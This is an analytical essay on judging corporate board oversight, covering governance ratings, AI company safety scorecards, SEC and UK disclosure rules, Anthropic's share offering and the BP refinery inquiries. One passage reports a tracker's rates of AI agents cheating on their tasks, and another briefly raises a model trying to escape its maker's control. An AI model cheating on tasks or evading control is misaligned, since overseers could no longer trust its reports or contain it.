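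An AI company that wanted outsiders to judge its board could keep transcripts of its board meetings and let researchers read them in confidence, as the Israeli companies did with their minutes. Directors might speak less freely if it did. The researchers would still need to ask the company's safety staff about dangers that, like GM's ignition switch defect, never came up in the boardroom.

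## Commercial ratings of corporate governance

Academic researchers have filmed the meetings or read the minutes of a couple of dozen boards. Rating firms can score thousands of companies because they work only from public documents. A major advantage of their scores over the confidential verdicts of reviewers and bank supervisors is that outsiders can check whether the companies with good scores later did better.

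Commercial governance ratings became popular after Enron collapsed. By 2008 investors, regulators, the financial press and the insurers who cover directors against lawsuits all used them, according to The D&O Diary's *Governance Ratings* (2008). IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008) noted that anyone could look up one rating firm's scores on Yahoo! Finance. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest rater, marketed its ratings by saying there was "no doubt" that they could have helped some investment managers avoid the huge losses at Enron and WorldCom.

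### From filings to a single number

A rater starts with facts from company filings, often recorded as answers to yes-or-no questions, and sorts them into categories. The board structure category includes facts such as how many directors are independent. The shareholder rights category mostly covers takeover defences, which let directors block a buyer whom shareholders might welcome. Pay and audit usually have their own categories too. The rater turns the answers into a score for each category, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

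The weights matter a great deal. Take two invented companies, Ash and Birch, with category scores out of 100:

| | Ash | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board structure | 90 | 60 |
| Shareholder rights | 40 | 90 |
| Pay | 60 | 70 |
| Audit | 80 | 70 |
| **Overall, with equal weights** | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| **Overall, with 40% on the board, 30% on audit and 15% on each of the others** | 75 | 69 |

Birch ranks above Ash when all categories have equal weight, but Ash ranks higher if the board and audit count for more. An investor hoping for a takeover bid could reasonably prefer equal weights, while one who fears fraud could reasonably give the board and audit more weight. The ranking can change with the weights only because each company scores higher than the other in at least one category.

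ISS ran more than 4,000 statistical tests of how governance variables related to measures of risk and performance, then weighted about 64 variables by how well they matched companies' past results. But even if none of the links were real, about 200 of 4,000 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

ISS also had a commercial interest in the scores. Companies paid it for help improving their scores, and it gave extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS courses, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010).

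### Four ratings and what happened next

Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, ran the first independent test of several commercial ratings side by side. They took the ratings of American companies on 31 December 2005 and compared them with later events:

- ISS's Corporate Governance Quotient (CGQ) ranked 5,059 companies in the sample against others in their industry.
- GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) scored 1,565 companies from 1 to 10, using hundreds of yes-or-no questions that it weighted "according to investor interest".
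- The Corporate Library (TCL) had analysts grade 1,906 companies from A to F, relying on their own judgement and looking for red flags.
- Audit Integrity's Accounting and Governance Risk rating (AGR) covered 6,714 companies. It mostly searched their accounts for patterns that resembled past frauds.

The researchers looked at restatements (companies' admissions that their earlier accounts were wrong), class-action lawsuits, profitability and share returns. They ran most tests both with and without adjusting for other differences between companies, such as size.

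| | Restatements | Lawsuits | Profitability | Share returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGR | Fewer | Fewer | Higher | Higher |
| GMI | Fewer | Fewer, but only after adjustment | No clear link | No link |
| TCL | No link | Fewer, but only before adjustment | Higher, but only before adjustment | Slightly higher |
| CGQ | No link | More, but only before adjustment | No link | No link |

*What followed a better rating, according to Daines and colleagues*

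They also tested market value relative to assets, with inconclusive results. CGQ, perhaps the best-known of the four ratings, had virtually no predictive power. AGR did best, and it had the least to do with boards. It probably worked because it examined companies' accounts, where aggressive accounting leaves traces. But most of its link with share returns came from the worst-rated tenth of companies, whose returns were about 0.86 percentage points a month lower than a standard model would predict.

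The links that did appear were mostly small. Companies one standard deviation (about 1.2 points) above average on GMI's scale had roughly a 5% chance of a restatement instead of 7%. To see whether the rating would help an investor, Daines and colleagues built a model that flagged companies with at least a 10% predicted chance of a restatement. Using only ordinary financial data, it flagged 98 companies, 11 of which restated. Adding the GMI rating raised this to 240, of which 28 restated. The model caught more of the 108 restatements, but about eight in nine of the companies it flagged still did not restate. The researchers tested the model on the same companies they used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

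CGQ's separate score for the board of directors did particularly badly and did not help investors identify weak boards. Companies with higher board scores went on to have slightly lower profits and share returns. This doesn't show that independent directors damage companies, because the researchers tested nine such sub-scores against several outcomes, and a few odd results are likely by chance.

### Raters who disagree

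If rating firms all measured the same thing accurately, their scores would match closely. CGQ and GMI had a correlation of 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, these two raters would agree on which of two randomly chosen companies was better governed about two times in three. The correlations between the other five pairs of ratings were all below 0.08, so those raters would agree about half the time, as they would by chance.

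The disagreement with AGR is understandable, because AGR was designed to measure accounting risk. Besides its main grade, TCL produced a checklist score for "best practices", which had a correlation of about 0.45 with CGQ. When TCL's analysts used their own judgement instead of a checklist, the correlation with CGQ was close to zero. Checklists therefore agree fairly well, but perhaps only because they are based on the same public facts.

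A rating should also stay fairly steady if a company's governance hasn't changed much. Takeover defences rarely change from one year to the next, and TCL's 2005 and 2006 scores for them had a correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.25 for CGQ's. ISS periodically updated its CGQ model, so many companies' scores may have risen or fallen even though the companies had changed nothing.

ISS, which also advises shareholders how to vote at company meetings, did not seem to rely much on its own CGQ scores. Daines and colleagues found only a weak link between a company's score and ISS's voting advice.

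### The raters' replies

Kellogg Insight reports that the rating firms first objected to the researchers' methods. The objection has some merit, because the share returns covered only the 21 months to September 2007, just before a financial crisis that would have been a harder and more useful test of boards. Daines and colleagues accepted that they might not have the right model, but invited the raters to publish a better one and report regularly on how well their ratings predicted later results.

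In February 2010 the owner of ISS announced that it was dropping CGQ. Its replacement rated companies in four separate categories, with no overall score, and ended the credit for attending ISS courses. Walter Gangl, a former director of a society for governance professionals, called the study by Daines and colleagues the "straw that broke the camel's back". The final version of the study, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* later that year, still concluded that the rankings did not give shareholders useful information. ISS went back to a single overall score in 2013.

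Investors may have good reasons to buy ratings that predict little. Buying a rating saves them the expense of collecting the underlying data, and a fund manager who bought one can say that they took care. So the popularity of ratings is not good evidence that they work.

Newer research has looked more at whether raters agree than at whether they are right. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The average correlation between their governance scores was 0.30, lower than for environmental or social scores. Most of the disagreement in the overall ratings arose because the firms measured the same things differently or chose different things to measure. Different weights explained little of it, so the example of Ash and Birch shows a real problem, but probably not the main one.

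### The index that academics built

Academics have built their own governance scores, usually by counting good or bad features and giving each the same weight. The most influential is the G-index, from *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003). It gives a company one point for each provision it has from a list of 24 that weaken shareholders' rights, mostly takeover defences. In the 1990s, an investor who bought the companies with the strongest shareholder rights and bet against those with the weakest would have earned about 8.5% a year more than a standard model predicted.

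Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found that the link between governance and share returns had disappeared in the period from 2000 to 2008. They argued that investors had learned to take governance into account when pricing shares. If so, governance may still matter to a company's performance, but share returns are a poor way to detect its effect because prices already reflect the quality of governance.

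*The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* (Bhagat, Bolton and Romano, 2008) found no consistent relation between governance indices and company performance. It concluded that the best governance arrangements depend on the company, which is also why governance codes let companies depart from their provisions.

In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) checked the G-index against the original company charters and found an error rate of more than 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between the index and returns. Researchers had used the index for nearly two decades, although anyone could in principle have checked it against the public documents it was based on.

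Even a perfectly accurate G-index would provide little information about oversight, because it measures how easily shareholders can remove directors. The threat of removal may encourage directors to do their jobs, but the index does not measure whether they do them.

### Grades for AI companies

Several groups now grade AI companies on safety. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates their published plans for managing risk, and Stanford researchers have scored their transparency. The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), last published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology.

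The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mainly from company documents, research papers and news reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven unpaid outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each expert graded the domains that matched their expertise and chose how to weight the indicators. The staff's institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

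| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall grade and score | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | F | D | F (0.65) | No |
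| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) | No |

An A is worth 4.0 and a D- 0.7, and the institute appears to round down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B- and xAI would narrowly avoid failing.

The order at the top does not depend much on the weights, because Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. The weights matter more lower down, where Z.ai is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud but has a worse grade for governance. Giving governance more weight would probably reverse the two.

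The governance grade has little to do with boards. One of its four indicators covers the company's legal structure and purpose. Anthropic, for example, has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors. The other three indicators cover whistleblowing. This emphasis makes sense, since GM's engineers knew about stalling cars years before the directors did, and a safe way to report problems might have helped. But a company could have an excellent whistleblowing policy and still have a board that never asks about safety.

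Board oversight comes up mainly in the domain on safety frameworks, which describe how companies will manage severe risks. The evidence there concerns formal powers. For example, a committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's board or trust can veto the release of a model. One expert criticised Meta's framework for giving its board no power over release decisions. The experts had no minutes or board packs, so they could assess how oversight was structured but say very little about how boards acted.

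### Silence and bad practice

The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, when scoring whistleblowing policies, its staff gave each company up to ten points on each of 29 items, and zero where they had no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy but described its policy in the survey, and Google averaged 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7. DeepSeek, which did not reply, scored zero, though it may have a policy that it keeps private.

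Some scores are also debatable. Anthropic scored zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Yet according to the index's own evidence on safety frameworks, complaints about the executive in charge of Anthropic's safety policy go to at least one board member. The index's staff may have wanted a broader channel, but a director would reasonably ask why this one earned no points.

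The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can tell how far the experts agreed. Agreement would also be less reassuring than it looked, because they all worked from the same evidence sheets, much as directors all read the same board pack.

The institute doesn't sell advice to the companies it grades, which makes it more independent than ISS was. But it has strong views. Its indicators include whether a company has answered its survey and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could oversee its risks carefully and still disagree with that call.

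### Do the grades predict anything?

The index's description of its methods does not include a comparison of past grades with later incidents, and nobody else seems to have published one. Such a study would have to use only grades from before the incidents, because the index now includes companies' safety incidents in its evidence, and a bad grade may partly reflect ones that have already happened.

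Nine companies are also too few to test whether grades predict later incidents. With nine, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Daines and colleagues found far weaker links among thousands of companies. Grading the same companies again every six months adds little evidence, and catastrophes are too rare to test the grades against.

Tests of AI models offer a rough comparison with the grades. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, based on results from the security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often agents cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, which fits the company's failing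 grade. Google received a single grade, but its Gemini 4 Neon did fairly well, cheating in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%. The tracker is not entirely independent of the companies, since Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Cheating on a test is not a safety incident, and a model's behaviour is at best an indirect measure of its maker's board. A better study would list in advance the incidents that should count against a company. The institute could start such a list with its next edition and publish each expert's grades anonymously.

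## The US rule requiring companies to describe board risk oversight

Rating firms and scorecards depend on what companies publish, and before 2010 American companies published little about how their boards handled risk. On 16 December 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted 4–1 to make them disclose more. According to JD Supra's *SEC Tackles Proxy Disclosure Rules*, these were the first rules the SEC formally adopted under its chairman, Mary Schapiro, and they followed a series of proposals responding to the financial crisis. The crisis had shown that large banks could take risks that their shareholders, and apparently some of their directors, did not understand. The SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*, the release containing the rules, explained that investors wanted more information before voting or investing.

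### What companies must describe

Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's catalogue of what companies must disclose, covers risk oversight. A company must describe in its annual proxy statement "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the business, such as how the board organises this work, and the effect this has on the board's leadership structure.

Faegre Drinker (2009) told clients that the description of risk oversight would typically cover whether the whole board or a committee is responsible, whether the staff who manage risk report directly to that body, and how that body monitors risk. Companies must also disclose whether the chief executive chairs the board and explain why.

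The SEC's draft rule referred to the board's role in risk "management", and the final rule changed this to "oversight". *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, draws the same distinction. A company can comply with the rule without revealing whether its controls work. It need not disclose which risks directors discussed, how long they spent on them, what they asked or what managers then changed.

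The rule covers the structure of board oversight and a little of its conduct, but not its effect. In 2013, GM could have truthfully described its board's committees, risk presentations and quality reports without telling shareholders anything about the defective ignition switch.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last proxy statement

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company filed a proxy statement on 3 March 2023, a week before the bank failed. It described risk oversight in both generic and specific terms.

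| What the company disclosed | What a reader could learn | What remained unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board's risk committee oversaw risk across the company | Which directors to question | Whether they understood the bank's bonds |
| The committee met 18 times in 2022, compared with seven in 2021 | Something was taking up much more of its time | What that was |
| The chief risk officer had left the role in April 2022, and the company took about eight months to replace her | The committee had gone without its main specialist adviser | Why she left and how well others covered her work |

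The first disclosure is nearly useless for comparing banks, because US law requires large banks to have a risk committee. The other two are much more useful, but Item 407(h) doesn't require either.

Even the useful facts are ambiguous, since a committee that meets 18 times may be unusually careful or may be dealing with an emergency. The Federal Reserve's criticism of the board that year would have helped readers decide which, but it was confidential. Shareholders also got the news about the chief risk officer roughly ten months after she left the role, too late for it to be much use.

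### Boilerplate and the signal in a changed sentence

In 2022, SEC staff sent about three dozen letters asking companies to expand their descriptions of board risk oversight, according to *Staff Comments* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net that summarises a law firm's memo. Among other things, the staff asked why a board would keep direct responsibility for certain risks, such as cybersecurity, instead of giving them to a committee.

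Crowe's *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure* reproduces some of the requests. In one, the staff asked a company to explain why its leadership structure was appropriate by "addressing your specific characteristics or circumstances". The original explanation was presumably generic enough to fit almost any company. The staff typically asked for improvements in future filings, so a company could leave a vague description in place until the following year. Because the three dozen letters are not a random sample, they cannot show how common vague descriptions are.

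Research on company filings in general suggests that it is better to read them for changes. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared the wording of American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with earlier reports by the same companies. Most companies repeated much of their earlier wording. Those that changed it substantially later had lower share returns, by 1.88 percentage points a month in the test that showed the largest effect. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, so investors seem to have missed the changes at first.

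The study covered whole reports, which include lawsuits and financial results, so its findings may not apply to a paragraph about the board. Still, when a company stops mentioning regular meetings between its directors and its head of safety, the deletion may reveal more than the sentence ever did.

Christopher Ittner and Thomas Keusch studied whether the oversight practices that companies describe are associated with better risk management in a 2015 working paper, *The Influence of Board of Directors' Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity and Firm Risk-Taking*. They used companies' answers to a detailed risk management survey instead of the text of proxy statements. Companies with more extensive board oversight tended to have more mature risk management, and those with more mature risk management tended to take less risk.

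This is encouraging, but a cautious company may set up both a diligent board and good controls without either causing the other. A respondent who is proud of the company may also rate both too highly. And the survey asked for far more detail than Item 407(h) does, so the result provides little evidence about whether an investor could identify the better boards from their proxy statements.

### The cyber rule and the parts the SEC dropped

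In July 2023 the SEC adopted a more specific rule for cybersecurity risks. A company must describe in its annual report how the board oversees these risks, which committee, if any, is responsible, and how the directors learn about them. It must also describe management's role and the relevant expertise of the managers in charge. Separately, it must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

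The description of how directors learn about risks is the most valuable part, because GM's warnings did not reach its directors. Readers can also compare this description with the company's incident reports. If a company describes prompt reporting to the board and later admits that only its technical staff knew about a breach for months, investors have a reason to distrust the description.

The SEC's 2022 proposal would also have required companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise and how often the board discussed the subject, but the SEC dropped both requirements. On expertise, it accepted that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee cybersecurity without being specialists. Corporate Board Member's *The SEC Adopts New Cybersecurity Rules Requiring Greater Disclosure, Oversight* nevertheless suggested it might be time for boards to add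 someone with cyber experience.

The SEC was probably right that a label such as "cyber expert" would reveal little, since Enron's audit committee had accounting expertise and its oversight still failed. Dropping the disclosure of how often boards discuss cyber risk was the greater loss. The number of discussions is a crude measure, but readers can compare it from year to year, as they could with the number of meetings held by Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee.

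The SEC has since moved to reduce what companies disclose. In September 2026 it proposed abolishing the rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, and streamlining proxy solicitation and disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). In November it proposed reducing disclosure of executive pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

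These SEC proposals mainly address matters other than board oversight and cyber risk, and they would take effect only if adopted. But Item 407(h) is also a proxy disclosure rule, so it could be at risk if the SEC keeps cutting disclosure requirements. Losing shareholder proposals would also take away one way for investors to ask a board for a fuller account of its oversight than the rules require.

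### Britain's declaration

For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code requires a declaration as well as a description. The board should describe how it monitored and reviewed the company's risk management and internal controls, and declare whether the material controls were effective on the last day of the financial year. It should also describe any that were not effective and what the company is doing about them. Most of the first declarations will appear in 2027.

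Even a negligent board can accurately describe a committee's duties. But if directors declare that the company's controls worked, a later accident, audit or lawsuit may prove them wrong. Directors who know this have a reason to ask for evidence before they sign, and signing is riskier for those whose controls are bad.

Like a favourable board review, the declaration is weaker evidence the more often companies with bad controls also make it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies have effective controls, and that 95% of these declare them effective, as do two-thirds of the rest. A favourable declaration then raises the reader's estimate that a company's controls are effective from 50% to only 59%, while an admission that they are ineffective lowers it to 13%. A statement that the audit committee oversees risk leaves the estimate at about 50%, because nearly every company in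 both groups could make it.

Some evidence supports the assumption that so many bad companies would give themselves a passing assessment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of American listed companies to declare whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. In a 2012 study, Sarah Rice and David Weber looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had admitted the weaknesses at the time. Some managers may have hidden them, while others probably did not know about them.

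British boards also have a lot of freedom. They decide which controls are material, so a board could leave out the most important one. They don't have to hire an auditor to check the declaration, and under "comply or explain" they can skip it if they give a reason.

A declaration is also least useful for controls that a company rarely needs. For example, a control meant to contain a dangerous AI model could be defective for years before any event showed that the board was wrong.

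### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that trading was due to start on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering totalled 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to the company's closing announcement.

The 2009 rule did not yet apply to the company in early December. Perkins Coie's *Happy Holidays from the SEC* explained that companies going public have to follow the SEC's 2009 amendments only where the form they are filing calls for the relevant item. Form S-1, the registration form for a share offering, calls for some parts of Item 407, such as director independence, but not for part (h), which covers risk oversight. Duane Morris' *SEC Finalizes Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* links the risk-oversight requirement to the proxy rules.

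Anthropic should therefore have to describe its board's risk oversight when it first asks its new shareholders to elect directors, presumably in 2027. The cybersecurity rule should apply to its first annual report, also due in 2027. For an AI company, that rule covers part of catastrophic risk, because thieves could misuse a stolen model.

According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company's trust elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic repeated this on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later.

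Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is its president and chairs the board. A checklist would show that the chief executive and chair are different people, which usually counts as good governance. A shareholder would also want to know whether the other directors find it harder to challenge a chief executive whose sister is both chair and a fellow executive. Under the 2009 rule, Anthropic will have to explain why this leadership structure is appropriate.

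The company wrote far more about its risks. They fill more than 90 pages of the filing, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

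The length of a company's risk disclosure is a poor guide to how well its board oversees risk. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they weren't warned, and disclosing a risk does not show that any director is monitoring it.

Commentators have also asked who can stop a dangerous release, which is the question that matters most for oversight. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wrote that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. But Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board. Both can be right if managers hold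 the power to pause a release. Shareholders would then need to know whether the directors hear about a disputed release before or after it happens.

Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued that the mission "needs machinery".

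Few of these statements could show that a board had neglected safety. The account of who elects the directors could be false, but it concerns the board's structure. The warning about existential risk would be true whether or not the directors ever studied the subject.

Suppose Anthropic instead stated in its 2027 proxy statement that it had released no model that year before the directors received the results of every required safety test. One late report would make the statement false, and employees who knew the dates could tell. The company's lawyers would probably advise against making the statement because shareholders might sue if it were false, but that risk is part of what would make it informative.

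## Inquiries after disasters at BP, Pike River and Boeing

Companies write their own proxy statements, and shareholders can rarely check them against what happened in the boardroom. After a disaster, investigators can often read the papers the directors received and question the people who knew more than the directors did. The British oil company BP is an especially useful case because it had two disasters five years apart. An inquiry criticised the board after the first, and the directors hired an expert to check on the company's progress. The directors published a favourable account of their own oversight weeks before the second disaster.

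### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made a component of petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had placed near the unit for convenience. One trailer was 121 feet away. This account comes from *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a review by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

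According to the CSB's *Urgent Recommendation* (2005), most of the tower's 17 startups in the previous five years had produced abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, but the refinery had not investigated them as near misses. Thirteen days before the explosion, managers signed a work order acknowledging that the instrument measuring the liquid level needed repair, but they put off the repair until after the startup.

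Before finishing its own investigation, the CSB was worried enough to ask BP's board to commission an independent panel on safety oversight and culture at the company's American refineries. It wanted the panel to include employee representatives and experts from other dangerous fields, such as nuclear energy and spaceflight. BP agreed, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the 11-member panel.

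### How the Baker Panel gathered evidence

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concentrated on process safety rather than personal safety. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, while personal safety covers accidents such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one person at a time.

The panel and its staff visited all five of BP's American refineries and interviewed more than 700 people. Hourly workers spoke to them without a company lawyer or union official in the room, although BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers. The panel also read more than 340,000 pages of documents and surveyed the refineries' workforce, and 72% replied. BP cooperated voluntarily, but it withheld legally privileged papers and a few others that it considered sensitive.

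Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries, checking whether people followed the written safety rules. The fifth, Texas City, was already undergoing a similar audit under a settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. At the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, the consultants looked at rupture disks, thin plates that burst to release dangerous pressure. If pressure builds behind a disk, the disk will burst later than it should. For two years, operators' quarterly logs had shown too much pressure behind seven of the eight disks on one tower. BP fixed the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

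The panel had much less evidence about the directors. It interviewed the chief executive, John Browne, but had no direct contact with the board as a body. BP's company secretary gave a presentation on governance, and the panel received management's yearly reports to the board's safety committee, along with parts of some minutes. It could therefore learn much of what managers had told the committee in writing, but very little about how the directors had responded.

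### What managers told BP's directors

The yearly reports gave the safety committee warnings about dangerous equipment alongside good news about injuries.

| Year covered | Warnings about plant and safety rules | News about injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Three serious incidents at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland | Injuries causing days off work were 17% less frequent |
| 2001 | Equipment failure remained a high risk | BP was in the top quarter of its industry |
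| 2002 | Some sites had not fully adopted the company's standards | Injuries causing days off work were 20% less frequent |
| 2003 | Sites were applying the process safety standard inconsistently | Injury performance improved by 16% |
| 2004 | No material improvement in "widespread tolerance" of breaches of basic rules | Injury performance improved by 6% |

*Selected points from management's reports to the safety committee, as described by Baker and colleagues*

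The last warning, in the report for 2004, may not have reached the directors before the explosion, since the report for 2003 included events from early 2004. But the earlier reports should have been enough to make a director ask why managers kept announcing new standards when sites repeatedly failed to follow the existing ones.

The reports also left out the details that such a director would have needed. Managers above the refineries combined information from different sites before passing it up. This allowed data on individual refineries to be lost, according to a safety advisory that the Department of Energy (2007) issued so that its own nuclear and research sites could learn from BP.

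Suppose, for example, that five refineries each have ten overdue inspections. The next year, four of them cut the number to six while the fifth lets it grow to 20. The company's total falls from 50 to 44, so the directors hear of a 12% improvement even though the fifth refinery has become more dangerous. At BP, overdue inspections rose at Whiting between 2002 and 2004, and leaks increased at the refinery in Toledo, Ohio. In the report for 2002, managers told the committee that they would monitor both measures, but Baker and colleagues found no discussion of the results for either in the later reports.

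### How falling injury rates misled BP

BP had become better at preventing everyday injuries, but it wrongly treated this as evidence that its refineries were unlikely to explode. The two kinds of accident have different causes. Handrails and seat belts prevent falls and road injuries but don't fix a faulty level gauge. Everyday injuries are also far more common, so they make up most of a company's injury total until a catastrophe happens.

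According to the report the committee received for 2005, BP's performance, excluding the Texas City accident, was consistent with its historical improvement. This was probably true of the injury figures, but the excluded accident showed why those were the wrong figures to rely on.

Baker and colleagues suggested an index that would count incidents that the injury rate missed. In their example, a refinery with 400 employees has ten fires, eight reportable chemical releases and one large release of flammable material in a year. The fires and releases cause three injuries and a death. The index counts the death as ten and each other incident or injury as one, for a total of 32. Dividing by the 800,000 hours worked and multiplying by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 employees work in a year, gives a score of 8.0. If no one had been hurt, an ordinary injury rate would have been zero, but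 the index would still have been 4.75.

BP's managers did give the committee some figures on dangerous incidents. Major incidents involving failures of equipment or containment fell from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003, and "high potential" incidents, which could have been much worse, fell from 477 to 402. Baker and colleagues objected that process accidents are too infrequent for yearly trends to mean much. That is true of explosions, but chance alone would not usually produce falls this large. A better reason to distrust the figures is that the panel thought BP's refineries were probably under-reporting incidents and near misses, so less reporting may explain some of the fall.

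An AI company's directors could make a similar mistake if they judged safety by a fall in the number of harmful chatbot replies. The fall would be a real improvement, but they would learn little from it about whether the company could contain a model that tried to escape its control.

### Two verdicts on the same board

Baker and colleagues concluded that BP's board "has not ensured, as a best practice" that managers put an effective process safety system in place. The panel worded this carefully because its charter ruled out apportioning blame. It judged the board against a standard of excellence and did not accuse the directors of breaking the law. Bowman (2007), a panel member who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, told Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman* that there was a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well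 the company thought they worked.

The CSB approved its final report by five votes to none on 20 March 2007, according to its *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007). The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* repeats the agency's conclusion that BP's chief executive and directors "did not exercise effective safety oversight". BP's executives had told the Texas City refinery to cut its 2005 budget by a further 25%, despite three major accidents there in 2004. The board's committee monitored safety, but no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety.

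The agreement between the panel and the CSB is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because both knew about the explosion and the panel existed only because the CSB had asked for it. It is still of interest because assessors rarely publish two separate verdicts on the same board. The CSB blamed budget cuts, but the panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. They may have differed partly because the CSB was investigating what caused one accident and, under its charter, the panel was not to duplicate that work.

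The CSB asked BP to appoint a non-executive director with experience of refineries and process safety. BP instead took other steps, including adding directors with relevant backgrounds and having the safety committee review more safety measures. The CSB accepted these as an adequate alternative in May 2016, more than nine years after making the recommendation and six years after BP's next disaster.

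### The expert who reported to the board

Baker and colleagues also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report to it every year, for at least five years, on whether BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations. In 2007 the board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive who had served on the panel.

According to BP's *Form 20-F* for 2009, the annual report it filed with American regulators on 5 March 2010, Wilson agreed a work plan with the safety committee each year and visited the refineries. He reported to five of the committee's seven meetings in 2009, and BP published Wilson's annual report on its website. The company secretary's office paid for his work, so the refinery managers did not control his budget.

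This was a much stronger arrangement than an ordinary external board review. Wilson understood refineries and could check for himself whether managers' accounts were accurate. He also returned year after year, which made it harder for managers to make promises and then forget them.

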